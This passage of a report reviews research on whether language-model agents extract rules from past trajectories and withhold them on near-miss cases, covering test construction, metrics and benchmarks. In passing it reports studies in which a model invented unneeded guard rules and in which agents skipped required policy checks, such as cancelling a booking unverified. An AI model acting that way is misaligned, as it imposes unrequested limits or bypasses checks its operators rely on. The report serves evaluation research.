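# Whether language models can learn restraint: false positives on near misses when rules are extracted from agent trajectories

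## What it means to extract a rule from a trajectory, and what a near miss is

In this report, an agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that it can look things up, edit files or send messages for someone. As it works, it leaves a record of the instructions it received, the actions it took, what the tools returned and how the job ended. Researchers call this record a trajectory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, defines it more simply as a time-ordered sequence of observations and actions, ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩.

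A language model does not by itself retain anything from one task to the next. Developers therefore have models read old trajectories and write down what is worth keeping, often as a rule for taking or avoiding a certain action under a certain condition. Early examples are *Reflexion* (2023), which turned feedback on an attempt into a written summary for the next one, and *ExpeL* (2023), which kept a running list of insights from an agent's successes and failures. Luo and colleagues describe the general process as compression, in which a few rules replace a much longer set of trajectories. Compression discards detail, which can include the conditions under which an agent should not apply a rule.

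Take an example from bookkeeping. A reconciliation is a comparison of two records of the same balance, say a company's ledger and its bank statement, and the gap between them is the variance. Sometimes a finance team sets a threshold, an amount above which someone has to explain the gap. In March a user asks an agent for a reconciliation with a threshold of 500 euros, and adds an instruction: when there is a variance threshold, add a variance note, and when there is none, leave the note out. The agent adds the note and the user is satisfied. In April the user wants another reconciliation, for the same company and the same two accounts, with a gap of about the same size. This time nobody has set a threshold, so the agent should add no note. (The rule itself comes from TRACE, a test of rule-following that the company Nanonets presents in *LLMs search & retrieve rules, but still don't apply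 them*.)

The rule has the form "if C, do A". C, the trigger, is that the reconciliation has a variance threshold, and A is adding the note. The rule's scope is the set of cases where it should apply, which here means every reconciliation with a threshold. A positive case is a test case inside that scope, such as a May reconciliation with a threshold of 200 euros. The April job is a near miss because it resembles the positive cases but lacks the trigger. A request to translate an email is a far negative because it has nothing to do with the rule. Two reconciliations that are identical except that only one has a threshold form a matched pair.

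Adding a note in April would be a false positive, or over-triggering, and leaving it out in May would be a false negative, or under-triggering. Both labels depend on the rule. The April job is a near miss for the variance-note rule but a positive case for, say, a rule about how to write euro amounts.

Restraint means withholding a rule on near misses while still applying it to positive cases. An agent that never adds a variance note gets every near miss right, but it shows no restraint because it also gets every positive case wrong. Restraint differs from refusing harmful requests. A model declines to help someone build a weapon because of the damage that could follow. A stray variance note does little damage, and the agent still has to do the April reconciliation, only without the note. Restraint also differs from general caution. A very cautious agent could ask for confirmation before every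 step and still propose the note every time.

Developers face the same trade-off with skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load for a later task. Each skill has a short description that helps the agent decide when to load it. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that a description that is too broad causes false triggers, and that a skill never triggers if its description is too narrow.

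### Five steps from the record to the decision

Five steps separate the March job from the April job: recording the trajectory, writing the rule, storing it, retrieving it for a new task, and deciding whether to apply it. Any of these steps can cause an unwanted note in April.

Recording a job as it happens produces a trajectory. The danger is that the recording leaves out something needed to identify the rule. Suppose the software keeps the agent's actions but discards the user's message. The trajectory then contains a reconciliation, a threshold of 500 euros and a note, which fit at least two rules: "add a note when there is a threshold" and "add a note to every reconciliation". Even a very capable model could only guess from this record which rule the user meant, though general knowledge of accounting might make the right guess more likely.

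A rule is written from one or more trajectories. In *RIMRULE*, for example, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) run an agent on training tasks that require tools and keep the failed attempts. A language model compares each failed trajectory with a correct one to look for the reasoning mistake that caused the failure, then writes an if-then rule that leaves out the particulars of the case. In one failure, the agent asked a tool directly for the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev, and the tool found no data. The resulting rule was that if a query involves a specific family relationship, the agent should first work out the relatives in between one by one.

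Gao and colleagues keep a rule only if it has a clean if-then form, stays within a length limit and improves the agent's performance on the query it came from. The last requirement tests the rule on a positive case, so "Add a note to every reconciliation" would pass on the March job just as well as the correct rule.

Something similar happens when they thin out their collection. They look for the set of rules H that minimizes a sum:

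MDL(H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle that a good summary of data is short and still accounts for the data. L(H) grows with the total length of the rules. L(D | H) measures how well the rules correct the failures in D, and it rises when a new rule set loses corrections that the earlier set had made. The procedure deletes rules, or broadens a trigger from one tool to a whole category of tools, whenever this lowers the sum of the two terms. Because D contains only failures, the sum does not count a new failure on a task that the agent handled correctly before a rule was broadened.

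On new tasks from two tool-use benchmarks, the finished rules raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a small model, from 26.5% to 31.1% (ToolHop) and from 50.1% to 56.6% (BFCL). The rules helped more than they hurt overall, but they could still have caused errors on near misses, for which Gao and colleagues give no separate figure. They list overgeneralization outside a rule's intended scope among the risks.

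A model can also write a rule that the record does not support. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a model reviewed games that had supposedly failed and proposed guards, which are checks meant to prevent such failures. In 15 of 60 trials it proposed a guard that the games did not call for, and its reasons always involved repeated or already occupied squares. Many board games have rules about these, but this one did not, so the model had brought the rule from elsewhere. The wording of the instruction, which presupposed failures, had encouraged this. When the researchers instead made a neutral request for whatever guards the episodes warranted, the count fell to 0 of 60.

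Storing turns the written rule into an entry that software can search later. Some systems include a field for the trigger. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) uses extraction prompts that make the model fill in a "when_to_use" field for each memory, with conditions such as that a task requires counting similar objects separately. The model then has to write down some condition, though it may write the wrong one. Gao and colleagues store each rule both as a sentence and as a symbolic entry with fields for domain, context, action, priority and type of tool, and each field accepts only words from a fixed list. If that list had no word for "has a threshold", the symbolic entry for the variance-note rule would be something like "reconciliation: add note". The full sentence would still be stored, but the search runs on the symbolic entry.

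Real systems lose content at this point. *Trace2Policy* (2026) turns records of experts' decisions into a program. The program produced 23 false negatives on 139 held-out cases. Methods that worked from the written skills got 22 of those 23 right, so the relevant knowledge had been written down but was missing from the code.

Retrieval selects a few rules from the store for the new task and gives them to the agent, usually by pasting them into its prompt. Gao and colleagues first filter out rules whose scope doesn't match the available tools (rules about how to break up a task skip this filter), then rank the rest by similarity to the task and keep the top few. A near miss is similar by definition, so the agent will probably retrieve the variance-note rule for the April job. That isn't yet a mistake and may even help, because the user's instruction also covers what to do when there is no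 threshold, and the agent can't follow that part without seeing it. Failing to retrieve the rule in May, however, is a mistake that leads to under-triggering.

In the deciding step, the model takes the task and the retrieved rules and produces an action. In *RIMRULE*, the rule goes into the prompt as a sentence, and the model, rather than a program, has to judge whether the condition holds. The model might read "if there is a threshold", find none in the April request, and add the note anyway. It might also merge two rules that have different conditions. In *RuleTrek* (2026), models had to identify the rules that apply to complex scenarios, and they wrongly merged a game's movement rules for different travel paces.

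The April note alone doesn't show whether the model wrote the rule too broadly in March or wrote it correctly and then ignored the condition. Better wording of the stored rule would fix the first mistake but might not fix the second. What a study asks the model to do therefore affects what its results can show. Evidence is direct when the model itself extracted the rule whose use the researchers then tested. It is indirect when researchers supply a finished rule, or test only whether the model should act at all, because neither setup can reveal a mistake in writing the rule. *RuleTrek*'s error analysis is indirect evidence because it concerns picking out applicable rules, not learning them from past work. *RIMRULE* covers the whole process from trajectory to decision but doesn't test near misses.

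### Winston's near miss

The term "near miss" goes back to Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). Winston's program learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) go through the lesson that teaches it what an arch is.

The program first receives a scene in which one brick rests on two upright bricks, labeled as an arch. It stores the scene as a network of relations, such as which brick supports which. The next scene is the same except that the uprights touch, and the teacher says that it is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds the contact between the uprights, and marks that contact as forbidden. The third scene lacks the support relations and is also not an arch, so the program marks support as required. Finally, the teacher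 presents an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program widens its description of the top piece from a brick to any prism.

The two scenes that aren't arches are the near misses. Winston later told students in *Lecture 15*, "The examples always generalize, and the near misses always specialize." Positive examples alone would only have widened the program's idea of an arch. In the bookkeeping case, a learner of this kind would need to see the April job next to the March job, and be told that the April job gets no note, before it could treat "has a threshold" as a requirement rather than an incidental feature of March.

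This method requires a lot from the teacher. A near miss should differ from a positive example in very few respects, ideally one, so that the learner has few differences to search through. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) points out that Winston's teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented the concept internally. Minsky and Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could send the program "irreparably off the track".

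Nobody arranges trajectories this way. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) contrasts Winston's setup, which had a teacher and a small world of blocks, with the incidents that people in an organization recall, whose descriptions may mix many variables. Records of agents' work seem to mix them in much the same way. The April reconciliation might differ from the March one in its currency, size and requester, as well as in having no threshold, and a model that reads both has to work out which difference matters.

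Winston used near misses to teach a program, whereas people who build agents now often use them to test one. Agent Skills' *optimizing descriptions*, a guide for developers, recommends near misses as the most valuable negative test cases, defining them as queries that share keywords or concepts with a skill but need something else. Winston's later paper *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors* combined near misses and if-then rules with "censors" meant to prevent procedures from being misapplied.

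*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, to mean a policy check that an agent skipped without visible harm. In its example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says that she booked that morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. The outcome is correct because she was telling the truth. Rabinovich and colleagues found such skipped checks in 8% to 17% of the trajectories in which agents made changes to the system, even though the final result matched the expected one. The April reconciliation is not a near miss in this sense. But skipped checks also matter for rule extraction, because a model given the airline's record of this successful cancellation might extract the rule that the customer's word is enough.

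## How near-miss and negative test sets are built and scored

Suppose a model has read the record of the March job and stored the rule "add a variance note to every reconciliation", when the correct rule is to add one only if the reconciliation has a threshold. If a developer tests the agent on a hundred reconciliations that all have a threshold, it adds the note every time, as an agent with the correct rule would. The test also has to include reconciliations without a threshold, because the two rules give different results only there. More cases with a threshold wouldn't reveal the error, since both rules require the note, and neither would requests to translate emails, since neither rule applies to them.

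Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe the same problem in tests of language understanding. Test data often have systematic gaps, so a simple wrong rule can score well if the cases that would expose it are missing. They propose adding contrast sets, which are groups of test cases made by editing an existing case slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests.

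The gap can be larger for agents. On *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of unprompted reminders, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort handled 98% of the plain positive cases correctly but only 44% of the negative ones. Few benchmarks measure this gap. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), tests of when an agent should act on its own are rare, and they score whether the agent recalls a constraint but not whether it still has the authority to act on it.

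### Writing the cases

A test author starts by writing out the rule with all its conditions. The variance-note rule applies when the job is a reconciliation and has a variance threshold. Each near miss removes one of these conditions. Removing the threshold turns the March job into the April job, and removing the reconciliation might turn it into a budget report in which someone has to explain any overspending above 500 euros. A test that only removed the threshold would miss an agent that puts variance notes into budget reports. Removing both conditions is less informative, because if the agent leaves out the note, nobody can tell which missing condition was the reason.

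Everything else should stay the same, including the company, the accounts, the size of the gap and the tone of the request. Gardner and colleagues make only small edits so that the edited version keeps any accidental cues from the original wording. If every positive case contained the word "threshold" and no near miss did, an agent could pass by looking for the word. Some near misses should therefore mention a threshold that doesn't apply ("last year's threshold no longer applies"), and some positive cases should describe one without naming it ("explain any gap above 200 euros").

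Benchmark authors can check whether the wording gives away the answer. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 890 units, each with two similar skills, only one of which fits a given query. They trained a simple text classifier to pick the fitting skill without seeing the query. If the skill texts contained no clues, it would have been right about half the time. It reached 60% accuracy on the 466 units with a single query, and 73% on one type of conflict, so the wording gave away part of the answer.

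Each of the other units in the benchmark has two queries that call for different skills. For example, one query might ask for a map and a table of distances, and the other for the map alone. A skill that returns only the map is wrong for the first query and right for the second, so a system that always picks the same skill gets exactly one of the two right. Matched pairs work the same way in a test of restraint, where a system can't get both cases right by always applying a rule or never applying it.

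Gardner and colleagues advise experts to write the edits themselves, without involving models, because cases built around one model's mistakes mostly measure that model's peculiarities. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) reports a small example from a pilot, in which the researchers revised the wording of five test dialogues several times against the same software that scored them. They concluded that "tuned difficulty is manufactured difficulty", so they wrote the final 48 dialogues without consulting the software and measured each one once.

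A language model can still do some of the editing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* by having a model add one flaw at a time to the agent's text in highly rated trajectories, leaving the recorded tool calls unchanged. They used different models as judges so that no model graded its own work.

Far negatives are easy to write. For a skill that analyzes CSV files (plain-text tables), the Agent Skills guide says a request for a Fibonacci function "tests nothing" and recommends a request for a script that uploads the rows of a CSV file to a database instead. That advice is sensible for improving a skill's description, but estimating how often an agent will go wrong in real use also requires far negatives, because most of the agent's work will be unrelated to any given rule.

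Direct evidence requires the model to extract the rule itself, before it sees the test cases, from trajectories that contain enough information to determine the labels. Running every case twice, once with the model's own rule and once with a correct rule supplied by the researchers, helps locate the source of errors. An error that disappears with the correct rule probably came from how the model wrote its rule, while one that remains probably came from how it decided the case. Matched pairs used as training examples can't be reused in the test.

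### Rates, precision and pairs

The usual scores are all calculated from four counts: false positives (FP), false negatives (FN), true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN). True positives are the positive cases in which the agent applied the rule, and true negatives are the negative cases in which it did not.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
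- Youden's J = recall − false positive rate

Precision is the share of the rule's applications that were correct. Youden's J is a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negatives handled correctly. J is 0 for an agent that always applies the rule and for one that never applies it.

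Suppose a test has 100 cases of each kind, while in real use 5% of jobs are positive cases, 10% are near misses and 85% are far negatives.

| Kind of case | Rule applied in the test | Share of real jobs | Applications per 1,000 real jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive case | 95 of 100 | 5% | 47.5 |
| Near miss | 40 of 100 | 10% | 40 |
| Far negative | 1 of 100 | 85% | 8.5 |

Recall is 95%. The false positive rate is 40% on near misses and 1% on far negatives. Pooling the 200 negatives gives 41 errors, or 20.5%, which describes neither group and depends on how many negatives of each kind are in the test set. With 900 far negatives and 100 near misses, the same agent would have a pooled rate of 4.9%. J also depends on the mix, ranging from 0.55 with only near misses to 0.94 with only far negatives. A single false positive rate therefore means little without the mix of negatives.

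Precision also depends on the mix of jobs. In the test, the agent is right 95 of the 136 times it applies the rule, or 70%. In real use, it would apply the rule 96 times per 1,000 jobs and be right 47.5 times, or about 50%. Most of the mistakes come from near misses, though they make up only a tenth of the jobs.

J gives recall and the false positive rate equal weight, though one kind of error may do more harm than the other. *Signals and Queries* (2026) points out that when software selects which skills to show an agent, a false positive adds only a short description that the agent can dismiss after a sentence. If the right skill is missing, the agent can't use it. At that step a developer might reasonably accept a lower J for higher recall. False positives matter more once the agent is about to act, since a wrongly applied rule could then delete a file or send a message.

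*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) computes "trigger precision" from a skill's description alone. The score measures the distance between embeddings of the phrases about when to use the skill and embeddings of the phrases about when not to use it. It may reveal a vague description, but despite its name, it doesn't measure what an agent did on near misses.

Matched pairs can also be scored by the share of pairs in which the agent gets both cases right. An agent that adds the note at random in half of all jobs gets 50% of individual cases right but 25% of pairs. An agent that always adds the note also gets 50% of cases right, but no pairs.

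The total number of correct answers limits this share. Suppose the 100 near misses in the example are paired with the 100 positive cases. The agent then answers 155 of the 200 cases correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out the limits for such a total. The 45 errors can affect at most 45 pairs, which leaves at least 55 correct. If as many errors as possible fall two to a pair, they affect only 23 pairs, which leaves 77 correct. Knowing the rate on each side narrows this range further. Forty of the errors are on near misses, each in a different pair, so at most 60 pairs can be correct.

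There is a simple link to J. Call a pair reversed if the agent withholds the note from the positive case and adds it to the near miss. Then

J = share of pairs correct on both sides − share of pairs reversed

In the example J is 0.55, so the agent's results range from 55 pairs right and none reversed to 60 right and 5 reversed. Reversed pairs are worth checking because they suggest that the agent noticed the difference between the two cases but drew the wrong conclusion, or that someone mixed up the labels.

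Ding and colleagues use a related score for retrieval. They tested four published skill retrievers, which placed the right skill among the top three results for 90% to 94% of queries, but the conflicting skill also appeared there for 34% to 39% of queries. One of them, SkillRet, had a recall of 90% but returned the right skill without the conflicting one for only 56% of queries. This evidence is indirect because the skills were already written, and a later step might still choose correctly from the list.

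### Many rules at once

Even a low error rate adds up when an agent has many rules. If 23 rules each have a false positive rate of 1% on a job to which none of them applies, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misfires is

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21

So about one job in five contains an unwanted action, although each rule looks almost perfect on its own. Gautam and colleagues built a library of this size, with 22 skills for spreadsheet work.

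The errors may not be independent. The chance that at least one of the 23 rules misfires on a job could be anywhere from 1%, if they all misfire on the same requests, to 23%, if no two ever misfire together. Rules extracted from similar jobs may well share their mistakes, in which case fewer jobs are affected but each contains several errors. Testing the rules one at a time doesn't measure this overlap, so the developer has to load them all together and count the jobs in which at least one misfires.

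### Separating triggering from abstention in SkillCoach

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, apply several of these ideas to agents that choose from a library of skills. The evidence is indirect because the agents receive finished skills. Their main test has 50 tasks from 10 families. Each task comes with the skills that it requires, two unrelated skills, and three that look similar but don't apply. A program counts a skill as selected when the agent opens its instruction file, and then computes

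F1 = 2 × (required skills selected) / (skills selected + skills required)

If a task requires no skill, the agent scores 1 for selecting none and 0 otherwise.

F1 combines over-triggering and under-triggering in one number, so it does not measure restraint alone. An agent that needs one skill and opens it together with a similar but wrong one scores 2/3. An agent that needs two skills and opens only one of them gets the same score, even though it opened no skill it didn't need.

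A further experiment tests for the two errors separately. The models can list, search and read skill documents, and then either name the skills they would use or abstain, without carrying out the task. "Positive triggering" covers requests for which a suitable skill exists. "Negative abstention" covers requests for which the available skills are related but unsuitable, so each request is a near miss for those skills.

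Most models abstained at high rates on these requests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models don't invoke a skill just because a similar one appears, which counts against the idea that language models universally over-trigger. It is hard to say how strongly, because their discussion doesn't give exact rates or the number of requests. Models can also abstain because they are generally reluctant to use skills. This may explain some of the restraint of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6, which were weaker at triggering when a skill was needed. It is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which did better when a skill was needed.

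*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that agents universally over-trigger. Agents with access to 83 skills carried out 40 audits of blockchain programs. Only one setup, which used GPT-5.5, opened skills consistently, and the others did so sporadically or never. The skills were again supplied, and without negative cases the study can't give a false positive rate. But agents that rarely open any skill mainly under-trigger.

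A model that abstains when no skill fits may still pick a similar but wrong skill when a suitable one exists. When Zhu and colleagues replaced 50 unrelated distractors with 50 highly similar ones, GPT-5.5's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.59 and Opus 4.7's from 0.87 to 0.71. A test that contains only requests with no suitable skill would miss this kind of error.

The false-positive count also depends on what the test treats as applying a rule. A test that counts opened files would record a false positive if the model read the variance-note instruction in April, even though reading it isn't a mistake and the finished reconciliation could be perfect. For a rule about output, it is safer to check whether the note appears in the output.

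### Ambiguous labels, model graders and small samples

If the April request contains the phrase "the usual checks apply", and this company usually sets a threshold, reasonable people could disagree about whether the case is a near miss or a positive case. At least two people should therefore label each case independently, without knowing what its author intended.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two people compared 291 pairs of trajectories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues discarded cases that stayed ambiguous after a second review by models. This makes the labels cleaner, but in a test of restraint it probably also removes some of the hardest near misses, so the measured error rate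 may be too low.

Another option is to give such cases their own label. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) sorts events into must-fire, can-skip and must-skip sets. With a middle category, a tester can leave the disputed cases out of the main false positive rate and still report how the agent handled them.

Clear cases can have wrong labels too. Ding and colleagues gave two language models 96 units from their benchmark and asked which skill fitted. On 88 units, both models agreed with every recorded label. A review of the other eight found two faulty units, and a search for similar faults in the whole benchmark found three more. This kind of audit takes little work, but it misses a wrong label if both models agree with it. If 5 of 100 supposed near misses were really positive cases, an agent that made no mistakes would appear to have a false positive rate of 5%.

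A program can check whether a reconciliation contains a variance note. For vaguer rules, such as when to apologize to a customer, researchers often have a language model grade the output, and the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of real misfires (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of outputs without one (its specificity). If the agent misfires on 1% of far negatives, the measured rate will be 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, about six times the true rate. If the agent misfires on 40% of near misses, the measured rate will be 39%.

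*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity on cases that people have also labeled, and then correcting the reported rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.01, the true value. The denominator is the grader's J. Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is close to zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. Measuring the grader on one model's answers and applying the correction to another's is also risky. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler found that a shared correction can even reverse which of two models appears better, with apparently high confidence.

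Practical tests are often small. Agent Skills suggests about 20 queries, half of which should trigger the skill, with three runs of each. A negative query passes if the skill triggers in fewer than half of its runs, so a skill that misfired in one of three runs on every near miss would still pass them all. Even if ten near misses produce no misfires, the true misfire rate could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

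Estimates from 100 cases of each kind are also imprecise. For 40 misfires among 100 near misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%. For one misfire among 100 far negatives, it runs from almost zero to 5.4%. Far negatives make up 85% of the jobs in the example, so a misfire rate at the top of that range would lower precision in real use from about half to 36%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs roughly 300 far negatives without any misfire.

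These intervals assume independent cases, but near misses derived from the same rule or the same original job aren't independent, and neither are three runs of one query. Ding and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole groups of related cases. For BGE-M3, a general-purpose retriever, they report a recall of 81% on 1,235 queries, with an interval from 70% to 88%. If all the queries had been independent, the interval would have extended about two points in each direction.

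## What happens when models must recover rules from long records

TRACE (Task-Relevant Applied Constraint Execution), the Nanonets test behind the bookkeeping example, measures whether agents follow rules that people mention once and never repeat. The variance-note rule is one remark among hundreds in a long conversation about finance work. The test is unrelated to other work called TRACE. Nanonets offers to automate this kind of finance work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is hard.

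Each record is a single transcript about accounting tasks such as journal entries, reconciliations and month-end closing. The shorter version has about 670 turns and 100,000 tokens, the word pieces that models process. The longer one has about 6,300 turns and a million tokens. The rules appear within ordinary conversation, with no index.

In one task, the agent must explain a journal entry for two accounts with a balance of 45,000 euros. The task includes no rules, but three from the record apply: account names go in capitals, amounts take the form 45.000,00, and an entry lists the debit, the credit and the reason in that order. The agent should leave out the variance note because the task sets no threshold, and the import tag for assets from Chinese suppliers because no such supplier appears.

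Nanonets labels each rule separately for each task. Its 85 tasks have 498 labels, of which 193 mark rules to follow and 305 mark rules to leave alone. It lists 99 near misses, which it calls near-distractors because they look as if they should apply but don't, and 32 decoys for systems that use every rule they can match. Another 39 rules are conditional on something in the answer, and 10 are overrides, where a later rule replaces an earlier one. These four groups add up to only 180, and Nanonets doesn't explain how they relate to the 305.

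A language model grades each answer against a checklist that the agent never sees. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.8, passed 87.5% of the checks on the shorter records but passed every check in only 38.3% of tasks. On the longer records, no system passed every check in more than 10.5% of tasks.

The need to pass every check in a task could explain most of the gap between 87.5% and 38.3%, which Nanonets interprets as the difference between retrieving rules and following them. A task in TRACE has about six rules on average, plus at least one check on the facts. If an agent has a 0.875 probability of passing each check, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing seven is 0.875⁷, or about 39%.

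The published scores also don't separate missed rules from rules applied where they shouldn't be. Nanonets reports that 79% of failures involve a rule the agent didn't follow, not a wrong fact, but doesn't break that figure down into the two kinds of error. The overall score only loosely constrains recall and the false positive rate. If each of the 498 labels is one check and the agent fails 12.5% of them, it makes about 62 errors. If all 62 were missed rules, recall would be 68% and the false positive rate zero; if all were misapplied rules, the rates would be 100% and 20%. An agent that ignored every rule in the record would still pass 61% of these checks.

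The fall from 38.3% to 10.5% is just as hard to interpret. A longer record makes a rule harder to find, which lowers recall, but it might also make the agent worse at checking conditions. The sample is also small. The percentages match 18 of 47 tasks and 4 of 38, for a total of 85. If Nanonets divided the tasks this way, the 95% confidence interval for the longer records is about 4% to 24%.

TRACE doesn't cleanly compare models or prompts. The ten memory systems Nanonets tested all used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the answer, while the best coding agent used Opus 4.8, so a difference between them could come from the model or from the software around it. Nanonets did find that agents did better when they could search and reread the record as they worked. In its example of a failed search, a user asks for ledger entries for a shipment from the company HanCorp. The relevant rule is about deliveries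 from Shenzhen, and the search misses it because the request doesn't mention Shenzhen. This causes under-triggering before the model can judge whether the rule's condition is met.

TRACE provides direct evidence in the sense that the agent has to pick the rules out of the record itself. But someone in the record has already stated each rule, often with its condition, so TRACE tests whether the agent can find the statement and check its condition. An agent that learns from its own past work often has to infer the condition from what happened.

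### Rules that nobody states

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of inference and measures recall and restraint separately. In one task, an agent writes a program that counts the flight segments on each department's expense claims. The program has to leave out segments in "review queue B8", but the task doesn't explain what B8 is and gives only one example, the airline Lufthansa. After a wrong first attempt, the agent learns that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and that ITA Airways does not.

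B8 stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, an association of airlines. The test adds two positive cases, which are founding members that never came up during practice, such as United Airlines, and seven near misses, which are airlines that aren't founding members. Where possible, the researchers choose the near misses from other groups that Lufthansa belongs to. Applying the rule means leaving a record out of the count.

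The benchmark has 80 hidden rules in fields such as pharmacy reviews and port inspections, arranged in 20 chains of four. Earlier rules stay in force as new ones arrive. Before including a rule, Qiu and colleagues checked that their base model, GPT-6-Luna, could identify the members of the group but couldn't guess the group from the label and one example. The tasks are short, typically 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the difficulty comes from the inference, not the length of the record.

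They tested six published methods for having an agent keep notes and revise them after feedback. ACE maintains an itemized playbook, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a running summary, and GEPA revises the agent's general instructions. EvoSkill builds a library of skills, and ReasoningBank stores strategies and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. The sixth method, Training-Free GRPO, never stored anything. For comparison, one agent used no method and just saw its old practice programs and the feedback on them. The table gives results for GPT-6-Luna and a stronger model, GPT-6-Sol. The false positive rates are calculated from the share of non-members that the programs correctly kept.

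| What the agent keeps | Luna: recall | Luna: false positive rate | Sol: recall | Sol: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw practice history | 20% | 18% | 68% | 17% |
| ACE | 12% | 8% | 68% | 5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 12% | 5% | 76% | 10% |
| GEPA | 6% | 4% | 48% | 34% |
| EvoSkill | 2% | 16% | 41% | 47% |
| ReasoningBank | 9% | 49% | 7% | 79% |

Luna had low false positive rates with the first few methods because its programs hardly applied the rules to anything new, not because it showed restraint. This happened because its notes recorded specific cases. After the Star Alliance task, for example, the ACE playbook listed Lufthansa and Thai Airways as members and ITA Airways as a non-member, and included an instruction to go by the exact airline. A list like this is enough to pass the practice task. With ACE, Luna passed 95% of the practice levels but only 8% of the test inputs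 that contained unseen members.

With ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet, Sol found most of the unseen members and wrongly left out few nonmembers. This is the best direct evidence so far that a model can extract a rule and avoid applying it where it doesn't belong. Sol did much worse with GEPA and EvoSkill. It found far more members than Luna had, but it also mistook a third to a half of the near misses for members.

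ReasoningBank did worst. It retrieved advice such as "infer the full category behind a field-note example", and the resulting programs matched near misses more often than positive cases. This can happen because a near miss can resemble the example more than a true member does. Sol, the stronger model, made this sort of mistake even without notes or feedback. It guessed at categories such as airlines based in European countries, and its programs wrongly dropped 61% of the near misses, compared with 6% for Luna. Sol guessed more readily, and how it used its guesses depended heavily on how the software recorded feedback.

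To find where the mistakes arose, Qiu and colleagues had Luna classify the notes that ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet produced, without showing it any test results. When the notes named the right group or a broader one, or listed the group's members, the programs applied the rule to 89% of unseen members and 7% of near misses. When the notes held only the values from practice, the programs applied the rule to 9% of unseen members. Most failures of these two methods therefore began when the agent wrote the rule.

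However, the correct name alone didn't keep false positives low. When the researchers told Luna what each label stood for but gave it no feedback, recall rose to 49% and the false positive rate rose to 42%. When they gave ACE both the names and the feedback, recall was 66% and the false positive rate was 12%. The feedback included a near miss, ITA Airways, which may have shown where the group ended. The added step of writing notes could also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

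A general hint also helped a great deal. At the step in which the agent revises its notes, the researchers added a fixed text explaining that each label stands for a well-known named group and how to use the feedback to identify it, without naming any group. With ACE, Luna's recall rose from 12% to 62% and its false positive rate from 8% to 14%. Part of the reason for the extra false positives is visible in the notes, where ACE now recorded B8 as Star Alliance, which also includes airlines that joined after the founding.

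The explanation of the labels produced nearly all of the effect. Given alone under a neutral heading, it brought Luna's recall to 57% and the false positive rate to 9%, while the instructions on using feedback gave 15% and 2%. Luna had lacked an assumption about what kind of rule to look for.

Luna may have been right not to generalize, since two members and one non-member fit many groups. A careful employee might also keep a list until someone explained the label. To test this, Qiu and colleagues ran a version in which later practice attempts included another member, so that the first list failed again. ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet mostly added the new member to the list and still missed the one that hadn't appeared in practice. For the agent with the raw history, recall on that remaining member rose from about 20% to 42%, and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 13%. Turning the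 record into notes had apparently discarded the hint that lists don't work. The researchers ran each condition only once per chain, though, so small differences in these figures mean little.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

An agent that can state a rule may still not act on it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compare stating rules with acting on them in Hero's Journey, a text-adventure benchmark. The model reads accounts of earlier quests, in which warriors defeated guardians with various weapons. It then has to choose a weapon for a new guardian, buy it, travel to the guardian and fight. A hidden rule connects the guardian's class and role to the right weapon. The model gets enough accounts to identify the rule, plus four that follow no pattern.

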